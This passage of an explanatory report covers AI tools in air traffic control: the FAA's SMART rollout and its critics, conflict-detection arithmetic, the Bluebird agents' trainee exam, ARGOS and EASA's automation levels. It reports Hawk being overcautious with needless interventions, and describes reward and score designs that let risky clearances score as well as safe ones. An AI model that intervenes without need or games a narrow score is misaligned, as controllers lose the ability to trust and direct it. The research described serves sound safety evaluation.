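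By December, Bedford was describing a more modest role for SMART, helping airlines find better routes for the flight plans they submit. An airline can ignore advice about its flight plan more easily than a schedule set by the FAA. The advisory role is closer to what the FAA has reported doing so far.

Controllers keep their authority over separation, but traffic managers influence how much work that involves. If traffic managers follow a recommendation to route eight more flights an hour through a sector, its controller has eight more aircraft an hour to watch. SMART could also reduce a controller's work, since it takes staffing into account and could steer traffic away from a short-handed sector. Duffy expects it to reduce stress on controllers, but the FAA has not published the workload measurements that would show whether he is right.

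### What 180 flights can show

When the FAA announced the national expansion, it credited SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights in the system's first seven weeks. AVweb reported that each flight saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. That makes 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total.

It is also fewer than four flights a day, few enough for specialists to examine each recommendation closely. If nationwide use produces hundreds a day, they will have to work faster or add staff, so the first 50 days are little evidence of how well the reviews will work at that scale.

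The FAA's figures leave out the recommendations that staff rejected. For example, 180 accepted recommendations would be 90% of the total if SMART made 200, but only 9% if it made 2,000. The savings per flight could be the same in both cases, but the lower rate would suggest that SMART often overlooked something staff knew, or that they did not trust it.

It is also unclear what the FAA compared the flights with. The ten minutes might be the difference between the new route and the one the airline originally filed. But a controller might have given the flight a shortcut anyway, or the storm might have weakened and left the original route open. Some flights may also have lost time even if the average flight saved time, and moving one aircraft can delay another that is not among the 180.

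A fairer test would compare delays to every flight in the region on days when traffic managers use SMART and on randomly chosen days when they plan without it. Because the weather varies so much, the test would need many days of each kind. The FAA could also record SMART's predictions without acting on them and check later how accurate they were.

The figures do not cover safety, and official descriptions differ on whether SMART relates to it. FedScoop reported that the system's purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. According to the FAA's fact sheet, controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft, and SMART helps them do it. Fewer crowded sectors could plausibly make controllers' work safer, but 180 flights are far too few to show it. Even if none of them had a problem, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the problem rate is below about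 one flight in 60, and serious incidents in air traffic control are much rarer than that.

### The union, the airlines and Congress

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said at the launch that it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing SMART, so it declined to predict how the system would affect controllers. In the same statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, the union said that new technology should complement controllers' professional judgment.

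The FAA and Air Space Intelligence answer that SMART is for traffic managers and that controllers remain in charge of separation. This addresses the fear that software will take over controllers' jobs, but it doesn't explain why the FAA left the controllers' union out of the testing. Controllers handle the traffic that results from each recommendation, so they are well placed to notice when a plan that looks efficient nationally is awkward to work in a particular sector.

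Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched. He said he had learned that controllers had no training on it beforehand, and he accused the agency of using his constituents as guinea pigs. Duffy called the criticism "complete stupidity" and said better weather predictions would lead to better decisions. Better predictions would help, but Beyer was asking for evidence that SMART's predictions are better. A conversation with Bedford eased some of his concerns, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, though he later helped lead the lawmakers' October letter.

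The large airlines' trade association publicly praised SMART, and United's chief executive said it could do more to reduce delays than anything in decades if it worked as hoped. Beyer said that airlines were reportedly "panicking" in private about the hasty introduction. An airline could hold both views if it wanted the system but thought the FAA had introduced it too soon.

Dave Riley, a former FAA controller with more than 20 years' experience, was skeptical of the fears about SMART and called it a step in the right direction. But he thought the FAA was overstating its effect on passengers, because it would do little about the shortage of controllers. In April the FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers, more than 1,500 below its target.

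Twenty-five lawmakers asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they objected to starting in the busy airspace around Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some frontline staff had heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had completed a signed safety risk assessment and whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date. They also asked which AI models SMART uses, how it performs in severe weather or with poor data, and whether it counts as "high-impact" under federal rules for government AI.

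The FAA told a news outlet by email on 13 October that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the program, three weeks after staff had begun using the system with real traffic. It again described how recommendations pass from the specialists to the Command Center and the local facilities. The email did not include the safety documents that the lawmakers had requested.

On the same day, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART and FMDS. They wanted it to examine the FAA's safety assessments, testing and certification plans, and training, and whether the agency had set measurable performance standards. According to MeriTalk, they set no deadline.

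The Democrats also worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means a language model inventing facts. The FAA describes SMART as predictive AI, which may not have this fault, and Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". But a forecasting program can still assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, for instance about a kind of storm that was rare in its training data. Outsiders can't tell which errors to look for without knowing which models SMART contains.

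### Who answers for a recommendation

April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat who co-led the October letter, wanted the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong". *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked in the letter how the agency would assign responsibility if a SMART recommendation contributed to an incident.

Suppose local managers accept a recommendation that sends ten extra flights through a sector near a storm. The controller falls behind, and two aircraft pass four miles apart where the minimum is five. Recordings would show what the controller told the pilots. To find out why the sector was so full, investigators would also need to know what SMART had predicted, who forwarded the recommendation and whether anyone at the facility objected.

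In their letter, the lawmakers asked whether the FAA uses the National Traffic Management Log or a similar system to record each recommendation and whether staff accepted it. They also asked how much weight controllers and traffic managers should give the advice, whether these staff can override a recommendation after their facility's leaders have accepted it, and how the FAA documents such overrides.

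The question about overrides matters because the FAA says only that local leaders may refuse. If the controller in our example warned a supervisor that the sector could not take ten more flights, and the supervisor kept to the plan, it would be unfair to blame only the controller's mistake. If the controller could have stopped the extra flights but did not try, the controller would bear more of the responsibility.

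The lawmakers also asked which official had approved SMART for operational use, when and on what basis, and whether the Transportation Department's leaders had directed or approved the launch date. They asked who would oversee the system independently, including through NTSB reviews after an incident.

The FAA's standard answer is that controllers retain responsibility for separation, so the controller in our example must keep those two aircraft five miles apart. That doesn't settle who is responsible for overloading the sector. The log would also matter for legal liability, which is a separate question.

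### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA stopped departures across the country from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. The timing led to speculation that SMART was to blame. Air Space Intelligence denied it the same day, as Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported.

Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had been installing a new router after a first attempt failed. The technician worked for L3Harris, which operates the FAA's telecommunications network. The second attempt made the network unstable, possibly because the equipment was faulty, and set off a flood of messages that overloaded old copper lines, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

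Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and that 17 of the 22 en route centres had unstable connections. This interrupted the data that controllers use to follow aircraft and talk to pilots, although some radar and radio links kept working. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and controllers guided them down using the equipment that still worked. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which the FAA had identified as another possible source. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

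Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor to the overload because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This conclusion is convincing because the agency has traced the overload to specific network equipment. The company's denial alone would have been less convincing, because it came before investigators had established the cause.

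The separation between the systems should keep a fault in SMART from disabling a controller's radar display, but a wrong forecast could still affect controllers indirectly, through the traffic managers who act on it. A sector could then fill with more aircraft than its staff could handle, even with every computer working normally.

SMART could also fail if the data it needs stop arriving. On the day it launched, a circuit failed at the FAA's Philadelphia facility, where a construction crew had already cut the backup line, and the FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast. Bedford argued that moving data to cloud services would provide more backup routes. SMART is already cloud-based, but it still can't make a good forecast without incoming data. For now, traffic managers can fall back on their older tools. Once FMDS has replaced those tools, managers will need another way to plan during an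 outage.

### The November letter and the December hearing

Twenty-four House Democrats, led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote to Bedford on 24 November about the national expansion. They asked what data justified it and what would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed. They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA.

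The lawmakers wanted answers by 30 November. Bedford told the House aviation subcommittee the next day that the FAA had expanded SMART because aviation companies and other stakeholders wanted to try it on routes outside the Washington area. That is a reasonable argument for a wider test, since storms and traffic patterns differ around the country. But the October letter had described the 90-day evaluation as a step to complete before nationwide deployment, and Bedford confirmed that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines.

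Larsen was not satisfied with the assurance that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. He said that if that were true, the aviation unions should be saying the same, but "we are hearing the opposite".

Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford said that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and had kept SMART separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks. A safety officer may catch problems, and the separation limits some kinds of damage, but neither measures how good SMART's recommendations are. If the FAA chooses benchmarks after seeing the results, it can more easily call almost any outcome a success. MeriTalk's account of the hearing mentions no written reply to the November letter.

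## How software works out which instruction to give

SMART's recommendations affect how many aircraft reach a sector. Software that advises the sector's controller has the narrower task of finding the right instruction for one or two aircraft, often with only a few minutes to spare. It first calculates whether aircraft will come too close to each other.

### Finding a conflict

The simplest method assumes that both aircraft keep flying in a straight line at a constant speed. Let r be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. The time until they are closest is

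t* = −(r·v)/(v·v)

and the distance between them at that moment, the miss distance, is

|r + v t*|

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. If t* is negative, the aircraft have already passed their closest point.

Suppose A is at (0, 0) and flies east at 480 knots. B is at the same altitude, 40 nautical miles further east and 34 further south, and flies north at 480 knots. Then r = (40, −34). Subtracting A's velocity (480, 0) from B's velocity (0, 480) gives v = (−480, 480), so:

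- r·v = 40 × (−480) + (−34) × 480 = −35,520
- v·v = 480² + 480² = 460,800
- t* = 35,520 ÷ 460,800 = 0.077 hours, or about 4.6 minutes

In that time, B moves 37 miles west and 37 miles north relative to A. It ends up 3 miles east and 3 miles north of A, so the miss distance is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 miles. The minimum is 5 miles, so this is a conflict, although the aircraft would be closer than that for only about 28 seconds.

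If B flies faster, it crosses further ahead of A. If it flies more slowly, the two come closer together:

| B's speed | Time to closest point | Miss distance |
|---|---|---|
| 408 knots | 5.0 minutes | 0 miles |
| 450 knots | 4.8 minutes | 2.6 miles |
| 480 knots | 4.6 minutes | 4.2 miles |
| 510 knots | 4.5 minutes | 5.8 miles |

A program that applies the 5-mile minimum literally would propose a remedy if B's predicted speed were 480 knots, but not if it were 510. The threshold is about 494 knots, so a 3% error in the prediction can determine whether the controller receives any advice.

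Errors of that size are hard to avoid. Karp and Iannotta, reporting on British research for the magazine Aerospace America, explain that controllers do not know the exact wind, how fast a pilot will climb or descend, or what cruising speed the aircraft will reach. Software has the same problem, and an error of 30 knots puts an aircraft's predicted position off by half a mile after one minute and four miles after eight.

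One defence is to require a wider gap for predictions further ahead. ARGOS, the prototype at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, does this, according to Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*. It requires 5 miles between aircraft now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. By that standard, B would be too close to A even at 510 knots, because 5.8 miles is not enough for a pass more than four minutes away. The drawback is that ARGOS would sometimes move aircraft that would have passed safely.

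### Choosing a remedy

The controller has many ways to keep A and B apart, such as descending one of them by 1,000 feet or turning A to the right so that it passes further behind B. Controllers usually give headings in steps of five degrees, which makes 72 headings for each aircraft, and there are about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. Software can choose among these options using expert rules, numerical optimisation, reinforcement learning or a search that simulates each option.

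Project Bluebird's agents are programs that choose clearances and issue them to simulated aircraft on their own. One of them, Hawk, follows expert rules. Its developers interviewed controllers and instructors and turned their knowledge into a decision tree, a series of questions about the traffic that leads to an instruction. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

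People can follow such rules easily, but the rules cover only situations that their writers foresaw. They also prescribe a standard manoeuvre wherever the traffic looks familiar, even though it may not work there. For example, turning A behind B is a common solution, but it could put A in conflict with a third aircraft ten minutes later.

Falcon, another Bluebird agent, uses numerical optimisation. It represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, and scores possible plans for safety, efficiency and whether the aircraft leaves the sector as agreed. Its algorithm generates many variations of a plan and uses the best ones to guide the next batch, which can produce solutions that no one wrote a rule for.

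The weakness is that the result depends on what the developers put in the score. Suppose the score covers only whether the predicted miss distance is at least 5 miles and how short the route is. Turning A two degrees to the right would give a miss distance of 5.2 miles, while turning it ten degrees would give 8.8. The optimiser would choose the two-degree turn because it lengthens the route less. But if B then flew at 450 knots instead of 480, the two-degree turn would leave only 3.5 miles between them, while the ten-degree turn would still leave 7.4.

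Developers can add a wider margin to the score, but some of what controllers value is harder to express as a number. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that controllers expect tidy headings and regular traffic flows. An optimised path may meet every mathematical condition and still look erratic to them, and it may be awkward to put into the standard phrases controllers use on the radio.

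In reinforcement learning, a program trains on simulated traffic and receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many runs, it learns which actions tend to bring the highest total reward. It can find methods its developers did not think of, but it is usually difficult to explain why it chose a particular turn, or to prove that it will choose well in traffic situations that were not in its training.

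The reward also has to distinguish safe clearances from risky ones that happen to work. A program that loses points only when two aircraft come within 5 miles of each other scores the same for both. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, find this fault in an otherwise realistic system by Vouros and colleagues. They add that most earlier studies simplified the job. In one well-known example, every aircraft flew at the same level and the program could change only their speeds. Many others let the program turn aircraft but not change their level.

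Their own paper deals with another common fault of these programs, giving too many instructions. A controller says "turn left 30 degrees" once, but a program that learned to steer in small steps may order three ten-degree turns. Each order takes up radio time and the crew's attention. The researchers penalised frequent instructions during training, and the program learned to issue them in short bursts. Separate software then combined each burst into one clearance. In route-following tests, a program with only five basic actions performed about as well as one trained with 37. The scenarios contained only one or two aircraft in an artificial sector, so they show little about busy traffic.

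### Mallard: simulate first, then instruct

Mallard, a third Bluebird agent, combines expert rules with simulation. It proposes familiar manoeuvres, as Hawk does, but tests how each one would affect the whole sector before issuing it. Kent and colleagues describe a cycle of planning, checking, resolving and issuing that repeats every few seconds.

In the planning step, Mallard takes the positions, speeds and flight plans of all aircraft in the sector or due to enter it within 15 minutes. It gives each one the most efficient plan, ignoring other traffic. Under this plan, the aircraft climbs to its preferred level, follows its route and descends as late as it can while still meeting the level agreed with the next sector.

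Mallard then checks all the plans together by simulating up to an hour of traffic. It uses BluebirdDT, a "digital twin", or detailed software copy, of British airspace. The twin covers the en route airspace around London and includes realistic uncertainty about how aircraft will fly, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). Mallard's design calls for several versions of the future besides the expected one:

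- The wind differs from the forecast, so aircraft reach crossing points earlier or later than planned.
- A pilot responds slowly. If an aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute and its crew start a minute late, it will be 2,000 feet lower than planned.
- Radio communication fails for 15 minutes. Every aircraft continues on its last clearance, and the controller cannot correct anything.

If a simulation shows any conflicts, Mallard starts with the earliest and classifies it by whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their paths and their relative speeds. Each class has a ranked list of remedies. For two aircraft at the same level on crossing paths, the first suitable remedy might be to descend one of them. Mallard adds that change to the plan, leaves the rest of the flight unchanged and simulates the whole sector again.

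If the descent creates a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard can try to solve that as well, or go back and try a climb instead. It can make at most three changes in a row before it has to go back. With five possible remedies at each step, the search could involve up to 155 revised plans (5 + 25 + 125). It usually needs far fewer, because it stops at the first complete plan that passes every check, even if a shorter route exists. Mallard may not reverse a change, such as a move to the right, until the conflict that required it has passed. This rule prevents it from switching back and forth between two remedies.

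Once Mallard has a safe plan, it issues each clearance only when a particular condition is met, such as two aircraft being more than 5 miles apart laterally. If a headwind delayed an aircraft, Mallard would hold back the instruction to rejoin its route until the other aircraft was far enough away. A plan tied to the clock could give that instruction at a fixed time, such as 14:23, even if the two aircraft were still too close.

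If the search finds no safe plan, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. The researchers count this as a failure in their tests.

The search is manageable because Mallard works only in airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes. Each route has a centre line and a lane 3.5 miles to either side, so the outer lanes are 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps an aircraft within a mile of its lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in opposite outer lanes. If two aircraft are head-on, Mallard can send each to the lane on its own left. Both crews must comply, because moving only one aircraft would leave them 3.5 miles apart.

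The lost-communication check matches how NATS teaches its trainees to ensure separation even if no further instruction gets through. This makes Mallard's design promising, but a simulation can check only the situations its developers include. An inaccurate forecast or a wrong aircraft position would affect both the plan and the check. Mallard also assumes that crews follow their clearances and that there is no severe weather, and it may perform poorly when several aircraft converge at once.

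The tests of Mallard so far are preliminary. Active controllers and instructors reviewed example scenarios and found that its decisions broadly resembled their own reasoning. The developers had built the main parts of the system and tried it on a small set of training scenarios with isolated conflicts. It resolved these conflicts without causing new ones in the simulation. The developers had not yet measured how often it keeps aircraft apart in normal traffic, or given it the full assessment used for Hawk and Falcon.

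### The trainee controllers' exam

That assessment is called Machine Basic Training. Carvell and colleagues adapted it from the five-month Basic course that new trainees take at the NATS college, and published the results in January 2026. They wanted a test closer to the real job than the simplified problems in most research. The course's objectives come from British licensing rules, and instructors already know how to judge whether someone has met them.

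Human trainees work through about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway before they take their exams. The researchers recreated the exercises in BluebirdDT over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors. Agents could use the practice exercises freely, but the exam exercises were a hidden test set, as they are for trainees.

The simulator also had to reproduce the conflicts that the college had designed. The researchers fed it the clearances from 46 earlier trainee runs and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. The average sideways error was about a quarter of a mile or less in each exercise. At least 92% of aircraft stayed within error limits that instructors thought unlikely to change the conflicts, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

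For the exam, each agent controlled three simulated sessions of 30 minutes. An instructor watched each session and wrote a report on four competencies:

- Safety means keeping aircraft apart by methods that remain safe if something goes wrong.
- Controlling means giving effective instructions, such as well-judged turns and timely climbs.
- Planning means spotting future conflicts and preparing for them.
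- Coordination means delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level.

The instructor marked each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considered the three reports together and gave a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The assessment has no fixed pass mark, so the assessor may overlook a small, isolated error but fail a candidate who repeats it.

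Both agents took the exam in January 2025. The developers then revised Hawk, which took it again in August.

| Agent and exam date | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit level. It did worse at controlling because it favoured highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that trainees learn.

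In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one missed by enough to involve two other sectors. It also tended to plan for the short term, with little account of the wider traffic. The developers revised Hawk to give exit levels higher priority, identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft reached its level. Written comments can be useful to developers in this way, since a score alone would not have told them what to fix. But some of the improvement may not carry over to different traffic, because three sessions are a small sample and the developers had studied detailed criticism of the first three before revising Hawk.

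The researchers also tested whether instructors judge such sessions consistently. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 sessions, some controlled by agents and others by human trainees. The Spearman correlation between pairs of instructors averaged 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was much lower when the researchers randomly shuffled the scores. Instructors were about as consistent when they judged agents as when they judged people.

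With seven raters, an average correlation of 0.59 implies a W of about 0.65, so the two figures are nearly the same measurement and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. They show that the instructors mostly agreed on which performances were better, but the instructors might still draw the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory in different places.

### Separation maintained, but not ensured

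Both agents failed on safety, although neither let any aircraft come too close together. The assessor noted no losses of separation in Falcon's sessions, but several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. Hawk also maintained separation throughout, according to the comments on it, but these listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

In the example of A and B, a controller who left both aircraft at the same level with B flying at 510 knots would have maintained separation, by 5.8 miles. But if B had slowed by 20 knots and the radio had failed, the aircraft would have passed less than 5 miles apart. A program that counts losses of separation would give this controller the same perfect score as one who kept the aircraft at different levels.

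Grading the method as well as the outcome makes statistical sense because each agent controlled traffic for only 90 minutes per exam. An agent that lost separation twice an hour on average, which would be disastrous in real traffic, would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 90 minutes without losing separation. An instructor who sees an agent give six clearances that depend on luck learns much more about it than one who knows only that it never lost separation.

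The objection that the exam holds machines to habits designed for people is weak for safety but stronger for controlling. When a flight departs from the forecast, software can recalculate every few seconds and correct it, while a human controller may be busy elsewhere. For safety, however, the correction still has to reach the pilot, who has to act on it, and a faster computer cannot repair a blocked radio frequency. In controlling, Falcon lost marks partly because its methods were unfamiliar. An unusual path can be safe, although it may be harder for a human controller to supervise.

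### What the exam left out

Carvell and colleagues left two of the human course's competencies, communication and human factors, out of the machine version. Communication covers clear speech, standard phrases and management of the radio frequency. Human factors include a trainee's attitude to training and ability to recover from mistakes.

The agents sent instructions as text in a fixed format and could send several at once. On a real frequency, two people who speak at the same time can block each other, as happened to one of the emergency vehicles at LaGuardia. The agents also did not have to check readbacks. Nor did they have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors, because the agreed exit levels were already in the system. Developers could switch off the simulated wind for an agent that could not handle it. A pass would therefore have shown only that an agent could do part of a beginner's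 job.

Language models are one possible way to supply the missing communication. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested nine of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the radio exchanges from a light aircraft's tour of the San Francisco Bay. They gave each model the pilot's real messages one at a time and compared its replies with those of the human controllers. The models reliably sounded like controllers but often got the operational content wrong.

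In one exchange, the controller should have ended the radar service and passed the pilot to Hayward tower with a new frequency. The model had been giving simple acknowledgements and replied "Roger". When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's words, the model gave the right facility and frequency. This suggests that errors can build up over a conversation even if a model can answer each message correctly. An example transcript from another flight helped, but longer lists of rules did not. More recent models may do better, but fluent phrasing is poor evidence that an instruction is right.

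### Bluebird since the exam

In a 2025 article for CANSO, the trade association for air navigation service providers, NATS acknowledged that the agents "failed this initial test" but said that passing had not been the aim. In November, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reported that controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon handle a simulated sector often found that the agents fell short of good controlling.

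The controllers also said Hawk could be too cautious. It treated one aircraft as a risk to another because the first was catching up at 12 knots. At that rate, an aircraft takes five minutes to gain a mile, and the controllers considered the risk negligible. They also could not understand why Hawk kept steering another flight that could have returned to its own navigation. Hawk could both fail to ensure separation and intervene needlessly, because both faults come from misjudging which traffic matters.

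Procter and colleagues also explain that Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, which complicates its satisfactory grade for planning in August 2025. The assessor had seen it position aircraft early for later climbs and descents. Rules can produce that behaviour without a plan for the whole flight, but it might fail if the traffic does not fit the rules. Falcon works out complete plans and optimises them together for aircraft that affect one another, though the controllers found these plans harder to interpret.

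The project's next major step is a live shadow trial, in which an agent would receive current flight data from the NATS control centre at Swanwick but give instructions only to aircraft in the digital twin. The researchers could then compare its decisions with those of the controllers handling the real flights. Data would flow one way, so the agent could send nothing to the operations room. Karp and Iannotta reported that the team planned the trial for 2026, and in January *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still described it as an aim.

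The simulator's accuracy will affect how well an agent appears to perform in this comparison. Once the agent turns a simulated aircraft, the traffic in the twin differs from the real traffic, and the simulator has to predict what would have happened next. In June, NATS (2026) presented Bluebird to other European providers at its research laboratory, separately from the tools in its operations room. A project researcher wrote in Stuff that Bluebird is still research and that NATS intends to keep people in the loop for the foreseeable future.

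### ARGOS in Maastricht

ARGOS is closer to use in a working control centre than the Bluebird agents are. According to Hendrickx, who leads the development of air traffic systems at Maastricht, every solution ARGOS proposes must avoid conflicts. ARGOS then tries to send each aircraft straight to its exit point and have it climb as early and descend as late as possible. It also has to keep aircraft inside the centre's airspace and arrange them in order at the exit.

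Solutions must also remain stable. If the best turn switched between left and right with each radar update, a controller could not use the advice, even if both turns were safe. More advanced requirements include avoiding areas that the centre has temporarily closed to ordinary traffic and solving several conflicts together.

The developers want to use machine learning only to predict an aircraft's speed and rate of climb from its type, airline, airports and the air temperature. The destination is useful because an aircraft with fuel for a long flight is heavier and usually climbs more slowly. ARGOS still uses hand-written rules to search for the instruction, so if it gives bad advice, engineers can check the forecast and the rules separately.

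ARGOS was still in development in 2026. In January, Carvell and colleagues called it the closest any system had come to automating controllers' decisions, but said it was not yet in operation. EUROCONTROL then invited companies to bid by 22 June to supply a programmer for the ARGOS display (*Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services*, 2026). This suggests the centre was still working on how controllers would see and use the advice.

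Maastricht's controllers already have a more modest aid called LORD, which the centre launched in March 2024. It displays safe and unsafe actions so that controllers can find a solution themselves, according to Momberger Airport Information (2024). EUROCONTROL's statement that the centre's tools only detect conflicts dates from 2023, before LORD's launch.

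## Who has the final say: controller, software or pilot

Maastricht's LORD display leaves the choice of instruction to the controller, while ARGOS would propose an instruction and, for some flights, send it without the controller's approval. Researchers and regulators describe such differences using levels of automation, which grade how much of a task the machine performs and how much authority it has over that task.

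### Four functions

Many of these schemes build on a model that the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The model divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each one to a different degree.

In the earlier example, aircraft A and B are due to pass 4.2 miles apart at the same altitude. A person or a system has to collect their positions, work out the miss distance, decide to descend A, and send the instruction. Most control centres have largely automated the first two tasks and left the other two to the controller.

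The researchers also described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If the software calculates the same descent for aircraft A at levels 5 and 6 while the controller is looking elsewhere, A keeps its altitude at level 5 but descends at level 6.

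### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used this model to classify AI. Its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. EASA sets out six levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
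| 1B | Helps the person choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction; the person can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions fairly independently; the person monitors it and can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person can override it when an alert shows that this is necessary | Limited |
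| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Not applicable |

*Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) still uses an older wording of the top level, 3B, which covers decisions that a person cannot override. Under that definition, a controller could be present but unable to override the system, whereas under the 2024 text no one is present.

The scheme is changing again. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the paper, with guidance for Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposed issue includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors the AI in place of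 a person. This would help only if the second system did not make the same errors as the first.

EASA gives each system one fixed level, based on the most it can do. If ARGOS only proposed instructions by day but sent them by itself at night, it would have the night-time level during the day too. A controller therefore can't tell from the level who is in charge at a particular moment. EASA also considers the person accountable throughout Level 2, even at 2B, where the AI can make some decisions without that person's approval.

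### Four tools on both scales

EASA's levels apply only to systems that use machine learning, so they fit some of these tools only by analogy:

| Tool | Gathers and analyses | Decides | Acts | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | Software | Controller | Controller | 1A |
| SMART | Software | Traffic managers, on the software's recommendation | Traffic managers and controllers | 1B |
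| Resolution advisory (an order to climb or descend from the onboard system TCAS) | Software | Software, with a narrow exception for the pilot | Pilot | No good match |
| Clearance sent automatically | Software | Software | Software | 2B or 3A |

SMART picks one plan out of many, so in the four-function model it automates part of the decision. In EASA's terms, however, the head of SMART's developer was right to tell KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision".

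A pilot must follow a resolution advisory in almost all circumstances. The advisory resembles Level 1B in that a pilot has to carry it out, but at 1B the person has full authority. The legal definition in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) doesn't make this difference clear, since it describes the advisory as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre", so one has to read the operating rules to find out who has authority.

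An automatically sent clearance would be level 2B if the controller watched the software and could stop each message, and level 3A if the controller stepped in only after an alert. If the controller chose a descent and the software only carried it out, the nearest level would be 2A.

### Consent, veto and division by flight

Four minutes before aircraft A and B are closest, software proposes that A descend 1,000 feet. Under a consent rule, the software cannot act on the proposal until the controller agrees. To decide, the controller needs to know whether another aircraft is below A and whether the next sector can accept A at the new level.

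The controller has less than four minutes to find out. The two aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other 14 seconds before their closest point. If the crew need 30 seconds to respond and the descent takes a minute, the controller has to issue the clearance 90 seconds before the aircraft come within 5 miles. This leaves 2 minutes and 16 seconds. If the controller does nothing, A and B will lose separation unless someone finds another remedy in time.

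Under a veto rule, the software might send the same clearance after 20 seconds unless the controller objects. The controller needs the same knowledge but has to find any reason to refuse within that time. If the controller does nothing, A descends, which solves the problem if the advice is right but may create a new one if the software has missed an aircraft below.

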